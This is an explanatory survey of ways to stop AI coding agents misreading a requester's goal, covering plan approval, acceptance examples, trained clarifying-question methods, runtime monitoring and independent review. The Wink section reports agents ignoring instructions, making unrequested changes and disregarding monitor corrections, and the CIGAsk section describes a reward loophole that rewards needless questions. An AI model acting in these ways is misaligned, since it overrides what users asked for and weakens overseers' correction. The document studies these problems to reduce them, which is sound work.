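Since reviewers miss some misread goals, it helps if the requester and the agent agree on the goal before work starts. A second program can also watch the agent and correct it during the run. Afterwards, tests and reviewers can compare the result with the original request instead of the agent's plan.

### Restating the goal and approving a plan

An agent can write down the goal as it understands it and wait for the user to agree. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), a position paper, describes the problem as a gap between the specification the user intends and the one the agent has inferred. Writing down the goal lets the user compare the two.

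Like a good completion report, an agent's restatement of the task should avoid the request's ambiguous word and name the rejected alternative, as in "I'll load more memes as visitors scroll, instead of splitting them into numbered pages." If the restatement mentioned only scrolling, a developer who has never thought of it as a separate design might approve it without noticing the difference from numbered pages.

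Some tools ask the user to approve a plan before they carry it out. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lets the user approve the plan and all its edits, approve the plan but review each edit, or send the plan back with changes.

Users can miss a misread goal when an agent shows them only a list of technical steps. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on laboratory instruments. Its approval card shows the objective the agent derived from the operator's message, along with the samples it may use, the budget and the method. Nothing reaches the instrument until the operator clicks "Approve". *Production-Grade AI Coding System for Client-Side Development* (2026) describes a system that produces a validated statement of the requirements before any technical planning.

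Approval can also make a misreading harder to correct. Once the operator approves the card, the laboratory agent works without further sign-off, and the software checks each experiment against the approved criteria. If the operator overlooked a wrong objective, those checks will enforce it. The coding agent also turns an approved plan into a to-do list. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness includes the current plan in every call to the model, and its prompt tells the agent not to expect approval. An agent that had planned infinite scroll would reread that plan at every step, even though no user had approved it.

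Users can't check a plan against a preference they haven't thought about. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people often didn't specify details, such as the brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent go against their preference. They would probably have approved a plan to "add toothpaste to the cart".

No published experiment seems to have measured how many misreadings restatements or plan approval prevent. Users in SWE-chat often interrupted Claude Code just after it had finished a plan, which suggests that plans prompt objections. But in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' small test, listing an agent's assumptions made reviewers faster without making them much more accurate. A direct experiment would use ambiguous requests, record what users meant by them, and compare no restatement, a restatement alone, and a restatement that also gives the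 interpretation the agent rejected. It would also have to measure the time users spent reading.

### Specifications with acceptance examples

An acceptance example is a concrete case with its expected result. To be useful, it has to pass under one reading of the task and fail under another. For example, "With 45 memes, page 3 shows the last five" rules out infinite scroll, which has no page 3. "A visitor can reach the 45th meme" doesn't help, because it is true of both pagination and infinite scroll.

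Examples can expose mistakes even in a formal specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), language models wrote conditions that a program must satisfy, and a verifier checked the code against them. Some code passed the verifier but failed concrete tests because the conditions were too weak or missing. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that specification but fail a test that expects 3, 1, 2 to become 1, 2, 3.

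Those tests worked because they contained correct expected results. If the agent writes the examples, it will base them on its own reading, so the requester has to write or at least confirm them. Confirming one line about page 3 takes much less time than reviewing a finished feature. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a study of small programming tasks, similarly concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

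Examples cover only the cases someone thought of, and they can also be too strict. An example that requires a button with a particular internal name would reject a good set of numbered pages, much as the SWE-bench tests rejected functions that weren't called get_annotation.

### Training models to ask better questions

A prompt that allows questions doesn't ensure that a model asks them at the right time. In one test with financial questions, a prompted 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 32.9 percent of the ambiguous questions and 41.0 percent of the clear ones. Three recent methods use reinforcement learning instead and differ mainly in what they reward.

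#### CLARITI

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. They first removed details from bug reports and measured which details best predicted whether an agent would succeed. Error information, such as a message showing where a program crashed, had the strongest association with success, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the details firmly.

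Training then scores each set of questions on four measures:

reward = ¼ (r_new + r_varied + r_answerable + r_relevant)

- r_new is the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the report.
- r_varied is the share that aren't generic or repetitive.
- r_answerable is the share whose answers appear in the full report, which stands in for what the user knows.
- r_relevant is the average weight of the questions' categories. Error information has a weight of 0.340, and expected behavior has a weight of 0.105.

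The checks run in this order, and a set of questions that fails any of them gets no reward. Otherwise, the model could score high on answerability with questions the user had already answered.

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 shortened bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 played the user and had the full report.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
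| No questions | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI made up three-quarters of the drop in success caused by missing information. It solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked 41 percent fewer questions. Only about 37 percent of each model's questions could be answered from the full report.

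For a bug that put stray spaces into a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's own spacing, which most people reporting a bug wouldn't know.

When the researchers removed the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions hurt performance by filling the agent's context with useless material. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Nano's questions raised success to 29.6 percent even though they were no more answerable than those of the model trained without the reward.

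CLARITI may help less with misread goals than with bugs. Its training favors questions about errors over questions about expected behavior, the category closest to the goal. Error information accounted for 26.4 percent of its questions, compared with 10.2 percent of GPT-5's, while expected behavior accounted for 16.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent of GPT-5's. Questions about errors don't suit a request like "could we paginate?", where the developer has no error message to share. All 250 reports in the test were incomplete, so the results don't show whether CLARITI would ask questions about a complete one.

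Vijayvargiya and colleagues justify the weights partly by saying that the details people most often leave out aren't the most useful ones. But their figures conflict. In a table, 65 percent of the incomplete reports lacked error information and 33 percent lacked the expected behavior, while the text reverses these numbers. If the table is right, error information is both the most useful detail and the one people most often omit, so this argument for the weights fails.

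#### CIGAsk

CLARITI's reward depends on the kind of question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, instead reward a question by how much the user's reply helps a model predict the correct answer. Their method, CIGAsk, adds up three parts:

reward = F + 0.3 × IG + B

F measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. IG is the information gain from a reply:

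IG = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

A separate copy of the model, which training doesn't change, estimates both probabilities. IG is limited to between −0.5 and 2. If the model asks several questions, each one gets its own IG.

If the question was ambiguous, B is +0.3 when the model asked for clarification and −0.3 when it didn't. If the question was clear, B is −0.3 when the model asked and 0 when it didn't.

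One test question was "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", but the table of accounts covered both 2018 and 2019. Suppose the unchanged copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without a reply. The model asks which year the user means, the user replies 2019, and the probability rises to 0.8. (Both probabilities are invented.) IG is then ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, which adds 0.3 × 1.39 ≈ 0.42 to the reward. If the final answer is correct, the total is 1 + 0.42 + 0.3 = 1.72.

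The table compares this with other possible outcomes.

| Question | What the model does | F | 0.3 × IG | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Asks which period, answers correctly | 1 | 0.42 | +0.30 | 1.72 |
| Ambiguous | Asks for "more context", learns nothing, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses correctly | 1 | none | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous | Guesses wrongly | 0 | none | −0.30 | −0.30 |
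| Clear | Answers correctly | 1 | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| Clear | Asks, learns nothing, answers correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

Training rescales IG separately from the other two parts before combining them, so the totals show which behavior the reward favors but not the exact size of each update. The reward also has a possible loophole, because IG has the same weight as the penalty for an unnecessary question. A model can increase its total reward by asking for clarification of an already clear question if the reply makes the correct answer more than about 2.7 times as likely.

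On 1,952 financial questions, the 7-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26.0 percent of the clear ones. In this collection, 16 percent of the questions are ambiguous. If the test set has the same share, about six in ten of the questions CIGAsk asked about were clear. A different model given the same training, Gemma-2-9B, did much better, asking about 81.3 percent of the ambiguous questions and 3.1 percent of the clear ones.

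Both additions to the reward, B and IG, helped. Without B, the model asked about only 17.1 percent of the ambiguous questions. Without IG, it still asked about 76.3 percent of them, but its answers after asking were worse, with an average F of 0.70 instead of 0.77.

Li and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The training also needs a correct answer for each question and a label for whether the question is ambiguous, and many agent tasks have neither. The researchers tested only question answering, where a wrong guess doesn't lead to hours of wasted work.

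#### CLEAT

The answer to a clarifying question can be informative without changing what the agent should do. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Knowing which airline the traveler prefers wouldn't help it choose, so it should ask when they need to arrive.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure a question's value by its effect on the result. If h is the conversation so far and z is something the agent could ask about, the value is:

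g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Q is the expected score if the agent is made to ask about z before continuing, and V is the expected score if it isn't. The agent may still choose to ask questions in the second case, so g measures only what the extra question adds.

During training, the researchers copy a conversation at one point and continue each copy with the same hidden user goal. Usually the agent proceeds without asking in two copies, asks the question that looks most valuable in two, and asks a different question in one. A question's estimated value is the average score when the agent asks it minus the average score when the agent proceeds. In an invented example, the agent scores 1 and 0 when it proceeds, an average of 0.5. If it scores 1 both times it asks about the arrival time, that question has an estimated value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it scores 0.5 when it asks about the airline, that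 question has an estimated value of zero.

A small program called the controller learns to predict these values from the conversation, so the agent doesn't need to run copies after training. The controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. This resembles the decision rule for when to ask, except that CLEAT learns the benefit of asking from results and counts the user's time only if the benchmark penalizes using it.

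The agent and the controller train together because the value of asking a question changes as the agent improves. Asking helps more if the agent gets better at using replies, and less if it gets better at working alone. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during the agent's training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across six tests.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with CLEAT asked before answering on 85.6 percent of the vague instructions in IN3, a benchmark of vague and clear instructions. It correctly chose whether to ask on 83.95 percent of all instructions, up from 65.74 percent before training. It recovered 67.58 percent of the missing details, weighted by importance, so an agent that asks can still lack about a third of what it needs. On another benchmark, it resolved every missing point in only 34.87 percent of tasks.

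CLEAT helps less when an ambiguity is hard to notice. A model first lists up to six missing pieces of information, and the controller can choose only from that list. If the model treats "could we paginate?" as complete and lists nothing, the controller has no question to evaluate. The controller also stops intervening for the rest of the run once it decides to proceed, so an agent that later finds two customers with the same name has to decide by itself whether to ask.

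#### Simulated users who know the answer

All three methods rely on a language model to simulate the user, and that model is given or can look up what the user wants. The simulated user had the full bug report in the CLARITI study and the intended meaning of each question in the CIGAsk study. CLEAT also requires rerunning a conversation several times with the same hidden goal, which isn't practical with a real person.

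To test the effect of an unreliable simulated user, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two smaller models that received the same information about the user's intent. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the larger model's reply matched that intent every time, but the smaller model's did only once. When asked which expense it meant, for example, the smaller model named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. After training with the smaller model as its simulated user, CIGAsk asked about only 46.2 percent of ambiguous questions, down from 87.3 percent.

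None of the three studies tested its method with real users, who can also be unreliable. The results therefore show what better questions can achieve when the user has a fixed goal and cooperates.

### Corrections during the run

An agent may need help after it starts, either because nobody checked its goal beforehand or because it has drifted from that goal. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system that Meta uses with its coding agents. A language model reads the record of a run at regular intervals. If it finds a problem, it writes a correction, which the software inserts into the agent's conversation. The agent keeps working during these checks, and the user doesn't see the corrections.

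In one case, a developer told the agent to use a code-review tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent began collecting and reading the code without the tool. Wink pointed out the instruction, and the agent ran the tool.

Wink looks for repetitive loops, failed tool calls and what Nanda and colleagues call specification drift, which includes ignoring instructions and making changes that nobody requested. In a sample of about 43,000 runs from before the corrections, agents ignored instructions in 15.95 percent and made unrequested changes in 6.62 percent. These categories include both misread goals and constraints that the agent understood but didn't follow.

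Another model judged whether agents recovered, based on up to 15 steps after the correction.

| Problem | Recovered, one correction in the conversation (%) | Recovered, several corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | 87.83 | 78.52 |
| Loops | 94.29 | 73.78 |
| Failed tool calls | 91.63 | 87.92 |
| All problems | 90.93 | 79.07 |

The figures for a single correction overstate how well one correction works, because an agent that doesn't respond to the first may get another and then be counted among the runs with multiple corrections. When the researchers manually checked a few dozen runs, about 14 percent of the recoveries the judge had reported were wrong. A run also counts as a recovery if the problem stopped and the agent made progress, even if the developer didn't get the right result.

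Some agents would have recovered without help, as the researchers saw when corrections arrived late. The benefit is smaller in comparisons with uncorrected runs. In one experiment, Wink found problems in 18.61 percent of its checks when it only observed and in 15.14 percent when it also made corrections. In a 15-day trial that split live traffic in half, engineers intervened 4.2 percent less often per session with Wink.

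The researchers also examined a sample of runs in which the agent didn't recover. The agent ignored the correction in 37 percent of them and stopped too early in another 22 percent. The tools or the editor failed in 19 percent. The model receives a correction as more text in the conversation, so nothing forces the agent to follow it.

Wink can remind an agent of an instruction, but it works only from the conversation. Like the monitor in *Failure as a Process*, it can't catch a misreading that doesn't contradict a written requirement.

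A system like Wink could still detect that the agent never asked and tell it to stop and ask. Nanda and colleagues report that corrections for specification drift sometimes lead the agent to end its turn and wait for the user. They consider the extra turns undesirable, although they think the corrections were justified. When the goal is unresolved, however, waiting may be what the agent should do.

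### Tests derived from the original request

After the work is done, a tester can write checks based on the original request without looking at the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when language models write tests after the code, the tests tend to confirm the code's interpretation and miss its defects, so a high pass rate can make incorrect code look correct.

Formal specifications can also misstate the goal. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for programs, some of which were incorrect. The models produced a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the incorrect programs. When a specification let an incorrect program pass, it was more often because the specification repeated the program's mistake than because it was too weak.

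*Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025) describes Specine, a system in which one agent writes code and another writes tests from the specification without relying on that code. If the code fails the tests, Specine takes this as a sign that the model misunderstood the specification and tries to correct its understanding. It doesn't do this for every task, because an unnecessary correction can break working code.

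A failed test can also mean that the tester was wrong. Suppose the tester assumes numbered pages but the developer wanted infinite scroll. An agent that automatically changes its code to pass the test would then replace the right design with the wrong one. When the test and the code reflect different interpretations of the request, the agent should show the requester the conflict instead of choosing one.

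*LM2Alloy* (2026) looks for conflicts between a program's documentation and its code. It has GPT-4o write a formal specification from each, and treats differences between the specifications as a sign that the documentation and code have diverged. The documentation might be out of date, so a difference is a reason to investigate, not proof of an error.

Independent tests can be too narrow as well. *SpecGuardBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can build reliable checks from written specifications, notes that researchers often validate a generated test against just one correct program. A test can pass that check and still reject other correct solutions. For the meme page, checking what a visitor can do would be safer than checking how the code does it.

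### Reviewers who don't see the plan

A reviewer who reads the agent's plan first may adopt the agent's interpretation of the task. The harness in *StateM* (2026) includes a review step that compares the code with the plan, the project's documents and its constraints. This can catch departures from the plan. But if the agent planned and built infinite scroll when the user wanted something else, comparing the code with the plan won't reveal the mistake.

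A reviewer could instead start by reading only the original request and the requester's other messages, and list the results that would satisfy the request. Next they would use the page and describe what it does. They would compare the two and read the agent's explanation only after that. A reviewer who had written down "numbered pages" would notice that they were missing, and one who had listed both designs would know to ask which one the requester wanted.

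The evidence for this is indirect. In Advani's study of customer-service agents, automated judges did best when they couldn't see the agent's closing message. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. Neither study gave work with a misread goal to reviewers who hadn't seen the plan. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same finished work, showing the plan to only one group, and counting the misreadings each group catches and the correct work it rejects.

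Withholding the plan from a reviewer can cause false alarms. If the developer agreed to infinite scroll halfway through the session, a reviewer who saw only the first message would object to the right design. So the reviewer needs everything the requester wrote, including replies to the agent's questions.

### Why a second model can repeat the misreading

The reviewer or tester is often another language model. It may find bugs that the first model missed, but if it receives the same ambiguous request, it may interpret the request the same way. Both models learned from human writing, and if "paginate" usually had one meaning in that writing, both may assume that meaning.

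The second model's agreement is no better evidence of what the requester meant than the agent's own passing tests, even if the second model interprets the request independently. It has only the request and its context, so it is equally likely to choose infinite scroll whichever design the developer had in mind. Using a different company's model doesn't help unless that model has other information.

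Disagreement is more useful than agreement because it shows the request has more than one plausible reading. If each of five models independently chooses scrolling with probability 0.7, all five will agree only about 17 percent of the time, so asking them would usually reveal the ambiguity. But if they share a habit and each chooses scrolling with probability 0.98, all five will agree about 90 percent of the time.

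Both outcomes have occurred. Two coding agents chose different lower limits in the gravitational-wave study, and three models produced identical currency figures from an incomplete specification.

A second model helps more if it has a different source of information, such as the project's existing pages or a conversation the first agent didn't see. It can also help to have the second model list every reasonable reading of the request. It may then notice that the user might want numbered pages, even if it would have built infinite scroll itself.

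### Comparing attempts built on different readings

Once someone has listed the possible readings of a task, a separate agent can build each one. Each agent's instructions have to state which reading to use, or all the agents may choose the same one. A program or another model can then look for a situation where the results differ and show it to the requester.

The two versions of the meme page differ when a visitor reaches the twentieth meme. The developer could answer one question: "Should more memes appear here, or should there be a link to page 2?" This is easier than reviewing two complete versions. If it is unclear whether the company's bank transactions include a subsidiary's, the program could show one transaction that appears in only one of the two lists.

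If the attempts give the same results in every situation that matters to the requester, nobody needs to ask about the ambiguity. This is hard to confirm, because a comparison can cover only the situations someone thought to try.

None of these studies tests whether comparing attempts catches more misreadings than simply asking a question before the work starts. Neither method can cover a reading that nobody thought of. Comparing attempts also takes more computation and, like delivering two versions, suits only work that can exist as a draft.
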